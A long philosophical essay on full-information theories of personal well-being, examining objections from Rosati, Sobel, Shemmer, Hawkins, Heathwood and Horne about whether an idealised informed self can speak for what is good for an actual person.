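A reliable way to tell a corrected belief from a changed value would make the evidence easier to interpret. One possible test is to vary the order in which the person receives the information. If the information only corrects her beliefs, the order should not matter, because someone who updates her beliefs properly ends up with the same ones whichever fact she hears first. If the result depends on the order, something other than her beliefs may have changed.

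Some changes of value do not depend on the order of experiences, so the order test misses them. A woman who takes up smoking and gambling may end up craving both, whichever came first. The test also gives false positives. A juror who hears a convincing alibi before the evidence against it may give the alibi more weight than if he had heard that evidence first, even though his values haven't changed. The test can therefore detect changes of value only in someone who already reasons perfectly, and even then it misses some.

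A second test is to remove the belief and see whether the old preference comes back. If the woman at the party hears that her friend was joking and the glass holds gin, she will want it again. The test also works well in the case of the psychologist Martin Seligman, who fell ill after eating a steak with béarnaise sauce and found that he could no longer stand the sauce. He still couldn't stand it after learning that a stomach bug had made him ill, so his dislike did not depend on a belief about the sauce.

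A change of values can, however, depend on a belief. Suppose a man becomes convinced that God loves the poor, and comes to care about them for their own sake. Years later he loses his faith, and his concern for the poor fades with it. His old preferences returned, as the test requires, but for those years he really cared about different things. The test is also hard to apply to information gained by experience. Mary can't unlearn what red looks like, and a procedure that made her forget might change other things about her.

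The most promising test is to ask the actual self in advance what she would count as discovering a mistake. The woman at the party will say that if the glass turned out to hold petrol, she had been wrong to want it. The woman in the village may well say that if she moved to the city and came to love it, that would show how the city changes people. Because the test lets the actual self decide which changes count as corrections, it fits Railton's concern that a person's good should not be alien to her.

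It matters that the question is asked beforehand, as Pettigrew's example of Deborah shows. She has a virus, and a child she conceived now would very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty, while a child conceived in three months would be in no such danger. If she doesn't wait, she will probably come to love that particular child so much that she wouldn't prefer to have had the other one. Her later view would be sincere, but it is no evidence that she would be wrong to wait. Pettigrew discusses a similar problem with nudges, which are small changes in how a choice is presented. If a nudge leads to an experience that changes a person's values, she may approve of it afterwards only because it changed them.

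Asking in advance avoids this, but it can still mistake a changed value for a corrected belief, or the reverse. Pettigrew's Giang values seriousness and sees no value in frivolity, but he would like to value frivolity a little more, so he considers spending more time with a friend who strikes a better balance. He would welcome the result in advance as an improvement, but it would still be a change in his values. By contrast, a man who despises manual workers because he falsely believes they are lazy might insist that only brainwashing could change his mind. If he spent a week on a building site and changed his mind, he would have corrected a belief, even though he had refused in advance to call it that.

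The answer also depends on what the person already thinks about her own desires. Two women might each spend a year in a convent and come to love the prayers. One entered because she suspected she had a vocation, and she would have said beforehand that coming to love the prayers would prove her right. The other went to write a book about nuns, and she would have said beforehand that it would prove only that a year of convent life can make anybody love the prayers.

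## Deciding whether the informed self speaks for the actual person

Suppose somebody solves these problems, and a bank clerk has an informed self with one settled character who understands every life open to her. This informed self wants her to leave the bank and train as a vet. On a full-information theory, becoming a vet could be good for the clerk even though she has never cared for animals. In 1995 Rosati asked why it should be, if the clerk doesn't care what her informed self thinks either.

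### What internalism requires

Rosati's question has force because of internalism. *Internalism about a person's good* (Sarch 2011) defines this roughly as the view that something can add to a person's well-being for its own sake only if she is capable of caring about it. The condition doesn't cover things that are good only as a means, such as a filling for a child who hates the dentist. The filling is good for her because it prevents toothache, which she does care about.

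Railton accepts a version of internalism that requires what is valuable for a person to connect with what he would find at least somewhat attractive if he were rational and aware (quoted in Hawkins 2019, *Internalism and Prudential Value*). Without that connection, Railton thinks, we would have "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good". Critics have since used this requirement to argue against his own theory.

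An example from Hawkins shows why people find the demand reasonable. Samia writes for a newspaper to make a living. Various people claim that writing is good for her in itself, but she gets no pleasure from it, it leaves her depressed and drained, and she sees no value in it. It is very hard to believe that writing is good for Samia in itself, even if it is a fine thing to do.

Internalists can't require that a person already care about everything that is good for her, since pineapple could be good for a woman who has never tasted it and doesn't yet want any. They usually require only that she would care under better conditions. But a person might care about almost anything under some conditions. If a blow to the head would give a man a passion for licking stamps, it wouldn't follow that licking stamps is good for him now.

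Rosati's solution, which she calls two-tier internalism, is to ask what the person thinks of the conditions. As Hawkins explains it, something is good for a person only if

1. she would want it for her actual self under the conditions that are ideal for judging her good, and
2. under ordinary good conditions, she cares about what she would want under the ideal ones.

Ordinary conditions are the ones most people are in most of the time, which rules out being asleep, drunk, delusional, clinically depressed or in the grip of an intense emotion. The man who hears about the blow to the head fails the second requirement, because the news gives him no interest in stamps. The woman who hears that she would love pineapple if she tried it probably passes, because the news makes her curious. Rosati, quoted by Shemmer, says that such information will "have pull for you, even if X itself still fails to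 move you".

### Two ways of not caring

If full information is the ideal condition for judging, full-information theories automatically satisfy the first requirement, because they define a person's good by what her informed self would want for her. Rosati objects that they do nothing to ensure that the second is met.

Her example is a woman who freely points out her friends' faults and may lack the empathy that her informed self needs. Suppose the informed self has felt what Anna feels when she hears what is wrong with her marriage, and now wants the woman to be gentler. The woman doesn't want to be gentler, and she may care just as little that her informed self wants it. She could say that anyone would want it after feeling what other people feel, and that she hasn't felt it. Norlin compares her to a chocolate-hater, who doesn't have to order black bottom pie just because an imaginary,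 chocolate-obsessed version of her would like her to.

People often lack only one of the two concerns. A man who doesn't want to give up salt may still be troubled to learn that he would give it up if he understood what it was doing to his arteries. He respects the opinion of someone who knows more than he does and otherwise resembles him, so internalism allows that giving up salt is good for him. The blunt woman has neither concern, so on Rosati's version of internalism, being gentler is not good for her, whatever her informed self wants.

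Norlin leaves open whether ordinary people would care what their informed selves wanted, which he says is an empirical question. The answer probably depends on how the informed self is described. Most people would listen to "you, if you had all the facts", but fewer might listen to someone who remembers dying a thousand times and has both loved and despised prayer, even though full-information theorists may mean the same person. A survey couldn't settle the matter in the theorists' favour, because they offer an account of everybody's good. If nineteen people in twenty cared what their informed selves wanted, the twentieth would still have a good he didn't care about.

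A person might also reject the informed self's wishes on the ground that the informed self is, in Rosati's words, "not really her". Rosati isn't sure how strong this objection is. She thinks people can give the informed standpoint authority if it addresses the concerns that made them want a bird's-eye view of their lives, even if the informed self isn't the same person in the ordinary sense.

She is more worried that the process might give the informed self traits the actual person would find repugnant. She argues that it requires so many changes that nobody can rule this out. For example, a woman who learned what a bully enjoys about bullying by feeling it herself might keep a little of that enjoyment. She would know more than before, but her earlier self would have good reason not to take her advice about how to treat children.

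Murphy compares this objection with Ronald Dworkin's objection to Rawls. Rawls defended his principles of justice by arguing that people would agree to them if they had to choose without knowing their own place in society. Dworkin asked why an agreement that nobody had made should bind anybody. Similarly, one can ask why a woman should defer to wishes that nobody has.

The comparison is only partly fair, because a contract binds people through their consent and advice doesn't depend on consent. A patient has reason to listen to a doctor without having agreed to anything, because the doctor knows about her health. On Railton's reading, the informed self is like the doctor, because she knows facts about what suits the actual self. The comparison is a stronger objection to theories on which the informed self's wishes make things good. On these theories, the informed self knows better than the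 woman what each life would be like, but she can't also have discovered which life is good for the woman, because her own wishes settle that. Beyond describing the lives, she can only report how someone with her character reacts to them, and the woman could sensibly accept the description but ignore the reaction.

### Advice and example

Railton can answer the chocolate-hater objection because, on his view, the informed self advises the actual self rather than setting an example to copy. An informed self who loved chocolate wouldn't recommend it to an actual self who hated it, just as Lonnie's informed self wouldn't prescribe whatever he wanted to drink himself.

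Shemmer gives the example of an uneducated labourer whose informed self has learned mathematics and enjoys proving complicated theorems. The informed self would like to spend the evening on a hard problem. If a person's good were whatever his informed self wanted for himself, a hard problem would be good for the labourer too, even though he might not be able to read it. Railton's theory avoids this result because it defines the labourer's good as what his informed self would want for him in his actual situation. Considering the labourer's schooling and tired back, the informed self may want him to have better wages and a quiet evening.

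The informed self might instead want the labourer to take evening classes, because he knows a joy that the labourer has never felt. If the labourer is twenty-five and has always liked puzzles, this could be excellent advice. If he is sixty and has always hated arithmetic, the informed self may just want somebody else to share his own enthusiasm. Railton's formula doesn't distinguish these cases, because in both an informed self considers the labourer's situation and wants something for him.

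Shemmer thinks the formula leaves out the standards that an adviser needs. In his example, John wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often. This desire is about what the neighbour should do, but it serves John and isn't evidence of what is good for the neighbour. Similarly, if the informed self wanted leisure for himself and hard work for the labourer, we should conclude that he had a perverse wish to see the labourer suffer. Railton's defenders assume that the informed self means well.

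Full-information theorists could add that the informed self is benevolent. But to be benevolent towards someone is to want to promote his well-being, so they would be using well-being to explain well-being. Shemmer also considers telling the informed self to pass on whatever he wants for himself, minus the things the actual self wouldn't enjoy. That would stop him from recommending expensive wine to a man who can't taste the difference, but it relies on the idea of enjoyment, which Shemmer thinks desire theorists were trying to explain.

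Railton's view offers a better answer. Hawkins reports that the informed self considers the actual self's position as someone about to occupy it. If John expected to wake up tomorrow as his neighbour, he would take more interest in how much sweeping the neighbour had to do. So the theory does not need to assume benevolence, because the informed self's ordinary concern for what happens to him will make him care about the actual self's life. This removes the circularity, but an informed self who expects to become the actual self also has a great deal to lose.

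### Desires the person could reasonably adopt

Shemmer's own proposal limits what the informed self may want for the actual person. His example is a man about to drink what he thinks is gin but is really bitter lemonade, which he dislikes. On Railton's theory, the man's informed self would want him to stop wanting the drink. If that happened and nothing else changed, his desire would vanish for no reason he could see, and Shemmer thinks it would be unreasonable to wish that on anybody. If the informed self instead imagines that the man knows everything it knows, he becomes just like it, and the difference between his good and its own disappears. So Shemmer has the informed self imagine that the man learns only what it wants for him. The informed self may want him to have a desire only if it would then be rational for him to adopt that desire, which depends on whether he, or somebody he could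 reasonably trust, could see the justification.

This works well when a glass holds petrol. The man could in principle check the contents, and he already wants to stay alive. Ice cream is a less clear case. Suppose he has only ever eaten chocolate, and his informed self has tried vanilla and prefers it. Shemmer argues that the informed self cannot justify this preference to him. Tasting vanilla caused the preference, but it gave the informed self no reason to offer someone who hasn't tasted it, unless vanilla serves a desire he already has. Shemmer concludes that the only workable version of Railton's theory leaves out things that people ordinarily count as part of their good, so we must give up either the theory or the intuitions.

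The verdict on vanilla is hard to accept, because the man presumably wants to eat things he will like, and his informed self can tell him that vanilla is one of them. Shemmer answers that this brings in a standing desire for pleasure, which makes the theory circular. But a theorist could say that a pleasant sensation is one that a person wants to continue while she is having it. That explanation doesn't mention her good, so a standing desire for such sensations doesn't seem to make the theory circular.

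His restriction is more plausible where nothing the person already wants supports the advice. In one of his cases, the informed self undergoes a religious conversion that her information permits but doesn't require, and she now wants the actual self to convert too. It would be unreasonable for the actual self to convert merely because she wants him to, and it is hard to believe that her conversion has made religion good for him.

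Shemmer also imagines a gay man whose informed self has had his first relationship with a woman. The informed self now feels disgust at homosexuality and wants the man to start changing his desires. The informed self even appeals to things the man already cares about, claiming to feel a delight that the man has known before and would like to feel again. The man can't check this, because nobody else can inspect the experience. But he knows the advice comes from someone who finds him disgusting, which is a good reason to doubt that it is for his benefit.

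### Whether the informed self would want her dead

Sobel suggested in 1994 that the informed self, who has perfect reasoning and vast knowledge that the actual self lacks, might regard the actual self's life as we might regard our own after severe brain damage. Many people say they would rather die than go on living in that state. If the informed self felt the same way about an ordinary life, a full-information theory would imply that a healthy, contented woman was better off dead.

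Railton gives the informed self a stake in the outcome by having her consider the woman's life as one she is about to enter. This makes the problem worse, because she is then contemplating the loss of nearly everything she knows. A detached adviser wouldn't feel that loss, but she would also have less reason to care what happened to the woman.

One reply is that the informed self would be judging the woman's life from the wrong reference point. People tend to judge outcomes as gains or losses from their own position, and in experiments a loss typically weighs about twice as much as a gain of the same size. If death is worth 0, the ordinary life 50 and the informed self's own life 100, then the informed self sees the ordinary life as a loss of 50, which she feels as −100. If she thinks of death as nothing and scores it 0, death looks better. But death is a loss of 100 from the same position,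 so she should feel it as −200. Measured consistently, the ordinary life is better than death, as it is on the original scale.

The woman has never had unlimited powers of thought, so she has lost nothing and doesn't miss them. An informed self who predicted her reactions accurately would know that a pay rise or a new friend would feel like a real gain to her. Healthy people made a similar mistake when they expected dialysis patients' moods to be much worse than they were, but they had the excuse of ignorance, which a fully informed self does not.

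This answers the version of the objection that rests on a bad forecast, but Sobel's comparison suggests another. Suppose a professor learns that after a brain injury he would be cheerful, would enjoy television and would never miss his work. He believes this and still says he would rather die, because he cares about understanding things and the injured man would understand very little. He has not misjudged how pleasant that life would be. An informed self who cared that much about understanding might take the same view of the clerk at the bank.

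It doesn't follow that the professor is a good judge of the injured man's welfare. After the injury, the man in the hospital enjoys his lunch and his daughter's visits, and hardly anyone would say that he should die because the professor would have wanted it. Some would say that the professor's wishes should still count for something, but those wishes at least belong to the man's own past, whereas the clerk never had her informed self's concerns.

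Another reply to Sobel is that the obvious advice would be to improve the actual self. If the informed self thinks so highly of her own condition, she should want the actual self raised to it, and whoever could produce an informed self could improve the actual self too. This would be a fair point if someone had produced an informed self, but most philosophers treat her as hypothetical, and the clerk can't acquire unlimited powers of thought by deciding to. A theory of the clerk's good has to rank the lives open to her, and the informed self may still find some of them worthless.

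The labourer's case raises a further difficulty, because he may not want to be improved if that means becoming someone who loves theorems. The reply would then depend on the authority that Rosati questioned.

### Defending the theory and doubting the test

Beaulieu argues that a person's ideals are among her motives. If so, the blunt woman who admires her gentle aunt already has a motive to listen to an empathetic informed self, even if Anna's feelings don't move her.

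He also argues that the changes full information makes to a person's motives are beneficial, so they don't undermine the informed self's authority. But it is hard to say what makes them beneficial. If they bring the woman closer to her own ideals, she has a reason to trust the result, but this covers only changes that her ideals favour. If they are beneficial because the informed self is glad of them, her authority rests on her own approval, and the informed self who was disgusted by the gay man could approve of that change too.

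Tupa also argues in his thesis that informed-desire theories can pass the internalist test. His view that descriptions are enough to judge a life makes this more plausible. An informed self who has only read about the convent and the army has not gone through any conversions or acquired any cravings, so she is more likely to have concerns that the actual woman recognises. Rosati's example of the blunt woman raises a doubt about this defence, because the informed self may need to feel some of what Anna feels in order to understand it.

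Sarch questions the test itself. He says Rosati makes the most comprehensive case for internalism, mainly through five independent arguments, and he thinks none of them succeeds. He agrees that two-tier internalism would be the best way to formulate the idea, but he believes it is false because no substantive theory of well-being is consistent with it.

Hedonism can conflict with two-tier internalism. Hawkins borrows the example of Miserable Maud, a religious ascetic who believes that pleasures come from the devil and arranges her life to avoid them. A hedonist thinks that more pleasure would be good for her. But if Maud doesn't care what a better-informed Maud would want, two-tier internalism implies that more pleasure would not be good for her. A full-information theory conflicts with two-tier internalism in the same way whenever the actual person doesn't care what her informed self wants.

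A theorist could avoid the conflict by saying that the theory doesn't apply to such people. But suppose a man distrusts his informed self so much that he doesn't care what that self would want about anything. The two-tier test then implies that nothing is good for him, not even clear fluids when he is dehydrated. His distrust shouldn't stop fluids from being good for him, so the second requirement is probably too strong.

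If Sarch is right, Rosati has faulted full-information theories for failing a test that every other theory fails too. This helps their defenders, but they can't simply drop internalism, because it is one of the two intuitions to which Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, traces the theories' appeal. Without it, they keep only the other intuition, that better-informed motives are improvements. Someone who believes that scholarship is good for everyone, interested or not, can accept that too, by saying that informed people are better at seeing that scholarship is good. A person's own wants would then be evidence about her good but would no longer determine it.

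### Goods a person has and goods she might have

Hawkins keeps a weaker form of internalism by separating a good that a person has now from one that she could have later. Hawkins thinks something is good in itself for a person at a given time only if she responds positively to it then, or is disposed to if she doesn't know about it. The response can be pleasure or simply valuing the thing. Samia has no such response to writing, so writing isn't good for her now.

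A choice doesn't have to pass this test. Hawkins gives the example of Maria, who is gifted enough to write very well and would find that the work suits her once she had survived a miserable apprenticeship. She enjoys nothing about writing now, but persevering is good for her because of what comes later. Likewise, a severely depressed man may get no benefit now from his family's love, but his family still has every reason to get him into treatment. Hawkins concludes that the facts about which choice would be best need not motivate the person choosing.

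Hawkins's main example is Miserable Martha, an artist with recurrent depression. A medicine would end the depression and slightly alter her personality. She could then have the healthy relationships that are now impossible and succeed at other things, but she would be much less creative. Hawkins stipulates that life on the medicine would be the best one open to Martha, and points out that even between episodes, an accurate account of it might not move her at all. Hawkins sees no problem in this, because people can't always care from a distance about what would be good for them.

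This makes Rosati's objection less serious, since the actual self's indifference to an informed self's advice doesn't show that the advice is bad. But Hawkins raises a different problem for full-information theories. The clerk might take her informed self's advice, spend six years becoming a vet, and find that she still sees no value in it. Full information was supposed to rule out such cases, but Hawkins notes that philosophers still doubt that it does.

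### When alien motives are a defect

An adviser whose motives exactly matched the person's would often be useless. In Loeb's example, someone wants to see a man hanged and then learns that the man is the defence lawyer. An adviser who knew this would lack the desire, and that is what qualifies him to give advice. The blunt woman may need an adviser who differs from her more deeply, because only someone with empathy may be able to see that Anna is about to stop inviting her to dinner. If the woman would hate to eat alone, the adviser can warn her, and she can act on the warning without acquiring any empathy herself. The adviser's empathy then serves as a source of information, and the advice rests on something the woman already wants.

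The case is different if the adviser knows that Anna will put up with anything, and wants the woman to be gentler only because the adviser now cares about Anna's feelings. This may be a good reason for the woman to be gentler, but it concerns Anna's welfare, not the woman's. An informed self who can't tell her sympathy for Anna from her concern for the woman is a poor guide to what would benefit the woman. The religious convert and the man disgusted by his own past make the same kind of mistake, since each recommends what suits the person he has become.

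The clerk is a harder case, because the advice doesn't rest on her present wants, or simply on the informed self's tastes. If six years among animals would make her love the work, she would pass Hawkins's test by then, but so would the man who took up stamps after the blow to the head. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* expresses the intuition that the standards for judging a person's life must not be "completely alien" to her own ends, and "completely" leaves room for a middle position. If the clerk has long wanted work that tired her out and was plainly useful to somebody, she has a reason of her own to try veterinary training, even though she could not have guessed that working with animals would satisfy that wish. If she has no such wish, her informed self can tell her only that the training would turn her into someone who was glad of it.

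Martha's informed self has to decide whether the same is true of the medicine. She can accurately tell Martha that she would be happy on it and would hardly miss her painting. Martha may find this reassuring if she wants above all to be well, but if she lives for her work, she may answer that not missing it is what she fears.

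## Limiting the information or accepting several informed selves

Someone can accept these objections and still believe that people usually want better things for themselves when they know more. She could limit the information, so that the informed self stays close to the actual one. She could also allow a person several informed selves who disagree, and perhaps let the actual person choose between them. Or she could decide that informed wants only help people find out what is good and don't make it good.

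Information can remove a mistaken desire, as with the bleach, or supply a missing one, as with the pineapple. In *Too many cooks*, Horne (2022) treats these as separate functions. A thirsty man who wants to drink from a river needs to learn that it contains sewage. Horne also imagines never having heard of kiwi fruit but loving it on first taste. A theory that uses less information, or none, still has to explain why the river water is bad for the man who wants it and why the kiwi is good for someone who has never wanted one.

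### Knowing only what she can know

Rosati's own article provides the basis for a more modest theory. Her two-tier test already relies on what she calls "ordinary optimal conditions", which Norlin reports include awareness of the available information. A theorist could define a woman's good as what she would want for herself under those conditions. Nobody would have to live a thousand lives, and the informed self would be the woman herself on a good day, so she would have little reason to treat that self as a stranger.

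The theory gives the right answer about the river if the council has put up a warning sign, since a calm man who has read the sign won't drink. But if nobody has tested the water, he would still want to drink, just as the sailor with scurvy would still refuse lemons. The kiwi is less of a problem, because people who have eaten one can report that it is sweet and a little sharp, and most people already like some fruit. Religious devotion is more of a problem if Sobel is right that some people can't learn what it is like from a description.

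Norlin suggests that theorists could count a person as fully informed when she knows "all she is capable of knowing", and he thinks Rosati might accept the result. Under this definition, the sailor's full information would include what he could have found out about lemons by trying them. In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind gave each of six pairs of sick sailors a different remedy, and the pair who ate oranges and lemons recovered best.

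But some people are capable of knowing very little. A man with severe dementia may keep trying to walk out into the snow in his slippers. His daughter tells him how cold it is, and he forgets within a minute. On Norlin's definition he already knows as much as he can, and he still wants to go out, so the theory implies that going out is good for him. A theorist could appeal to what he would have known before he became ill, but that brings back an informed self very different from the actual man.

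The phrase "all she is capable of knowing" may also fail to pick out a single body of information. A woman with money for one cinema ticket can see either of two films, but not both. Similarly, the eighteen-year-old who could become a nun or a soldier may be able to learn what either life is like for someone who has known no other, but not what both are like. What she would know as a nun differs from what she would know as a soldier, so limiting the information to what one person can hold may produce two informed selves instead of the original theory's one.

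Norlin regards the choice between full and limited information as mostly a matter of detail within one family of theories, and thinks it matters more whether the good looks the same to everyone. He says people confuse the two questions because they associate limited information with one person's viewpoint and full information with a viewpoint from which everyone would see the same thing. He is right that the questions are separate. Someone could hold that all calm, moderately well-informed people would want friends, and someone else could hold that complete knowledge would leave people wanting quite different lives. But the choice between full and limited information still matters a good deal in the case of the man in his slippers.

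### Dropping the informed self

Murphy (1999), in *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, goes further and drops the hypothetical conditions altogether. Most defenders of desire theories had by then moved to informed desires, but Murphy defends the simple theory, which counts actual desires. If a person's good doesn't depend on what an informed self would want, it doesn't matter whether such a self is possible or would speak for the actual person.

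The simple theory needs its own account of the river, and Heathwood (2005) offers one in *The Problem of Defective Desires*. On the version he considers, satisfying a desire for something for its own sake adds that desire's intensity to the value of a life, and frustrating it subtracts the same amount. Suppose the man's thirst has an intensity of 5, and on each of the next three days he will want, with an intensity of 8, not to be ill.

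drinking: 5 − (3 × 8) = −19

not drinking: −5 + (3 × 8) = 19

Heathwood says the drink, like the cherry pie, is good in itself and bad on the whole. To show that it is good in itself, he imagines both lives ending just before the illness begins. Up to that point, the man who drank has everything the other man has and, unlike him, isn't thirsty.

This explanation relies on the illness frustrating other desires, so it doesn't cover mistakes that have no further consequences. Suppose a man wants a colleague to fail because he believes she stole his idea. She didn't steal it, she fails, and he never learns the truth. The simple theory seems to count her failure as a benefit to him. The blog post *desires based on false beliefs* (2010) suggests that ordinary vengeful desires are conditional, which would avoid this result. The man wants her to fail on the supposition that she wronged him. If she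 didn't, the desire lapses, like a bet on a race that never takes place, and her failure neither satisfies nor frustrates it.

One can find out whether the man's desire has such a condition by asking him whether he would still want her to fail if she were innocent. He can answer from his present concerns without learning anything, so the question differs from an appeal to his informed self, though a critic may suspect that it is the same appeal on a smaller scale. People don't always have an answer ready, however. Someone who loves a painting may never have considered whether his love depends on its being genuine, and he may not know until he hears that it is a forgery.

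The simple theory can also explain why a kiwi would be good for a woman who has never wanted one. Heathwood counts a desire as satisfied only if the person still has it while she is getting what she wanted. He adds this requirement, which he calls concurrence, to deal with things people stop wanting as soon as they have them. It doesn't require her to have wanted the thing beforehand. As the woman eats the kiwi, she comes to want the taste she is having, so nobody has to want it on her behalf. If that desire has an intensity of 6, the life in which she tries the fruit is better by 6 than an otherwise identical life in which she doesn't.

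Philosophers disagree about whether subjectivists can do without idealization entirely. Lin (2021), in *Philosopher Spotlight*, describes his 2019 argument that they needn't appeal to the attitudes a person would have if she were fully informed or fully rational. Dale Dorsey argues that the heart of subjectivism does require idealized attitudes, though not idealized in the usual way. He thinks both critics and defenders have gone wrong by overlooking the very different roles idealization can play. For example, a theorist could do only one of Horne's two jobs, correcting desires that rest on mistakes without adding new ones. Her theory would then be right about the river case, but she would need something like Heathwood's arithmetic to explain the kiwi case.

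Idealization seems most needed for people who have adjusted their wants to oppression. A wife who has known only contempt from her husband may be satisfied with her marriage, but many theorists would say that her good depends on what she would want in better conditions. Lemaire (2020), in *Subjectivism without Idealization and Adaptive Preferences*, argues that such cases count against idealization. He thinks it is a mistake to erase or replace the wants she has, and that subjectivism without idealization can explain why her well-being isn't limited to satisfying them. One way to explain this may be to compare the total satisfaction in different lives, as Heathwood does. If she left, she might come to want friendship and respect and get some of both, and that life could contain more satisfaction than the marriage.

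The drawback is that the simple theory counts every desire in a life, however it arose. Heathwood accepts this for a man who buys a vacuum-powered haircutting device because of late-night advertising and is pleased with it. He sets aside a harder case of Derek Parfit's, in which a drug gives no pleasure but causes a strong desire every morning for another dose, and the addict has a lifetime's supply. If the desire has an intensity of 4 and he always satisfies it at once, then on this theory his addiction adds 4 × 365 = 1,460 to the value of each year of his life, but hardly anyone would take up the drug for that reason.

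Parfit's remedy was to count only a person's preferences about her life as a whole or large parts of it. Most people would prefer a life without the addiction, so this gives the right answer. But people tend to have preferences between whole lives without knowing what those lives are like, and philosophers introduced the informed self to deal with that problem.

### Too many voices

Loeb explains why it seems natural to expect one informed self for each person. People think of their knowledge and their motives as separate, so that perfectly informed people would all know the same things but each would still have her own motives. If so, a theorist can correct a person's beliefs without changing anything else about her, and only one informed self can result. But if some information changes her motives, the result may depend on what she was like when she received it.

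Sobel raised this problem in 1994, and his objection is known as "too many voices". A person's outlook changes over time, and there is little reason to expect her informed outlook to stay the same. Suppose a pianist never married, and that informed versions of her at thirty and at seventy both know exactly what a career and a family would be like. At thirty she is proud of her talent and prefers the career, but by seventy most of her friends have died and she prefers the family.

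A theorist who lets one informed self decide needs a reason for choosing that self. The pianist's informed self at the time of her choice has some claim, since that is when she needs advice, but so does her informed self in old age, when she has seen how things turned out. The theorist could insist that the two would agree if they really knew the same things, but that is a substantial psychological claim that needs a defence. Combining their views requires a rule for trading one off against the other. Pettigrew's weighted averages would serve, but a theorist explaining what the pianist's good consists in has to say what makes one set of weights correct. If he lets an informed self choose the weights, he has to say which one.

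Some defenders reply that they don't need a rule. On their view, one life is better for the pianist than another if all her informed selves prefer it. If some prefer the career and others the family, neither life is better for her, because the two aren't comparable. This reply preserves many judgements. For example, all her informed selves would presumably prefer the career without arthritis to the same career with it. The reply also fits how some people talk about their own lives. A woman who gave up music for her children may sincerely deny that either life would have been better.

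Lives that aren't comparable needn't be equally good. If the career and the family were exactly equal, an extra week's holiday every year would make the career the better life. But a week's holiday wouldn't persuade the seventy-year-old, so the two lives would still not be comparable. Suppose the pianist turns down a job with the extra week so that she can start a family, then changes her mind a month later and takes the same job without the extra week. The awkward result is that neither choice is a mistake on this view, but all her informed selves agree that she is now worse off than if she had accepted the original offer.

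The theorist can add a rule against ending up with something worse than an option one has already refused. That would rule out her second decision, but it wouldn't settle whether she should accept the offer in the first place. The incomparability reply therefore provides no guidance in choices like hers, when people most want it.

The reply also depends on which informed selves count. If all the selves that count must agree, admitting another can only reduce the number of lives the theory can rank. Sobel feared that an informed self might think an ordinary life hardly worth living. If even one version of the pianist thought so, the theory could no longer rank a long and contented life as better for her than an early death. It would be sensible to exclude that version, but the theorist would need a reason that didn't amount to disliking her opinion.

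### Greenie and her advisers

Horne's main example of someone with too many informed selves is Greenie. She wants health, happiness, interesting work and close relationships, and she very strongly wants to protect the environment. She might do equally well as a conservationist in Rangat, a marine biologist in Port-aux-Français, a climate scientist in New York or a green-technology investment banker in Brussels. She might also do well as an eco-terrorist who blows up coal-fired power stations, since she could find purpose in the work and be devoted to her comrades.

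People who believe in objective values can rule out the last option because it is wrong to kill people and destroy their property. Horne argues that theorists who rely only on Greenie's desires can't rule it out, so they face even more options than their opponents. His argument covers what people have reason to do as well as what is good for them. A theorist concerned only with well-being may accept that terrorism could be good for Greenie, just as a career in burglary might be good for a burglar.

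Greenie's informed selves can't settle the matter by discussion, because the conservationist is horrified by the terrorist's violence and the terrorist despises the conservationist's comfort and modest results. Horne rejects the idea of following the self who most resembles the actual Greenie. Several selves may resemble her equally, depending on whether one counts her values by their number, their strength or how long she has held them. Besides, theorists turned to informed selves because actual people are so often mistaken, so resemblance to the actual person is a doubtful reason to follow a particular self.

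He also considers letting the selves vote. Under the Borda count, a voter choosing among three options gives two points to her first choice, one to her second and none to her last. Suppose three of Greenie's selves rank conservation first, banking second and terrorism last. Two others, who care only about cutting emissions fast, rank banking first, terrorism second and conservation last.

banking: (3 × 1) + (2 × 2) = 7

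conservation: (3 × 2) + (2 × 0) = 6

terrorism: (3 × 0) + (2 × 1) = 2

Banking wins, but if terrorism had never been an option, conservation would have beaten banking by three votes to two. So whether Greenie should become a banker would depend on whether she could have become a terrorist, although none of her selves ranked terrorism first.

Horne is fairly confident that some voting procedure would overcome the technical problems. His deeper objection is that Greenie could hardly ever know the result of the vote. Even if she knew it, she might reasonably not care, because the selves who voted for banking could have incompatible reasons. The result also depends on how one counts selves. If information could turn Greenie into a hundred slightly different bankers but only one conservationist, somebody has to decide whether the bankers get a hundred votes. The same question arises for a parliament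 in which delegates bargain on behalf of the selves.

Horne's own proposal makes the right informed self depend on Greenie's own choice. If she were aware of all her possible informed selves, she would choose to be one of them, and she should do what that self would want her to do. He compares this self to a trustee, who uses her own judgement on someone else's behalf, rather than a delegate, who only passes on instructions. Horne thinks people already reason in a similar way when they choose a role model, or turn down a powerful job because they don't want to become the kind of person who would succeed in it.

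Horne argues that Greenie can go wrong even if she is allowed to choose among her informed selves, because those selves change when she does. If she chooses the biologist and then behaves like the banker, she may seem to be doing what one of her informed selves would want. But on Monday the banker was an informed version of a woman who had made no plans. By Tuesday Greenie has committed herself to biology and bought warm clothes, and an informed version of her has to take that into account. Her informed selves may still include a banker, but not the same one as on Monday.

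Horne defends letting Greenie choose between her informed selves, even though her ignorance is the reason for relying on them. On Horne's account, information rules out options that only a mistaken person would want, and her choice decides between those that remain. By that stage every candidate is well informed and consistent, so none of them will advise her to drink from the river.

This is a good reply about the river, but Greenie can make the same kind of mistake when she chooses between the selves. Suppose she has only read a description of each. She may choose the banker because she wrongly believes that bankers like her decide which power stations get built. The banker knows that they don't, but still recommends her own life because she loves it for other reasons. Greenie has then mistaken one life for another, much as the woman at the party nearly mistook petrol for gin. If Greenie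 instead learns what every candidate's life is really like, she has to judge between many lives, which Sobel and Rosati doubted was possible.

As a middle course, a theorist could require only that Greenie have no false beliefs that affect her choice. Someone would then correct her about bankers, and she could judge the candidates as the woman she is now. But she may still pass over the self who would suit her best, because that self's happiness depends on something Greenie has never experienced and finds unappealing when it is described to her. The proposal therefore seems to handle false beliefs better than unfamiliar goods.

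Her choice may also depend on when she makes it. Horne acknowledges that his solution works only if Greenie would respond to the candidates in some determinate way. She might choose the terrorist after seeing the effects of an oil spill, but the climate scientist after a week with her elderly parents. Treating either choice as authoritative would be as arbitrary as giving authority to the pianist at thirty or at seventy.

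*On the limits of idealized values* accepts much of this. It argues that hypothetical selves can't tell a person what to value unless she chooses to let them, and that she "must actively create" herself. But if only Greenie's choice makes one self the right one to trust, she can't regard that choice as a discovery about what is good for her, and Enoch would ask why she needed accurate information to make it.

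### Informed preferences as evidence

A theorist can answer Enoch by agreeing that an informed self's preferences don't make a life good for someone. On this view, those preferences would be evidence of what is good for her, because well-informed people are often good at noticing what is good for them.

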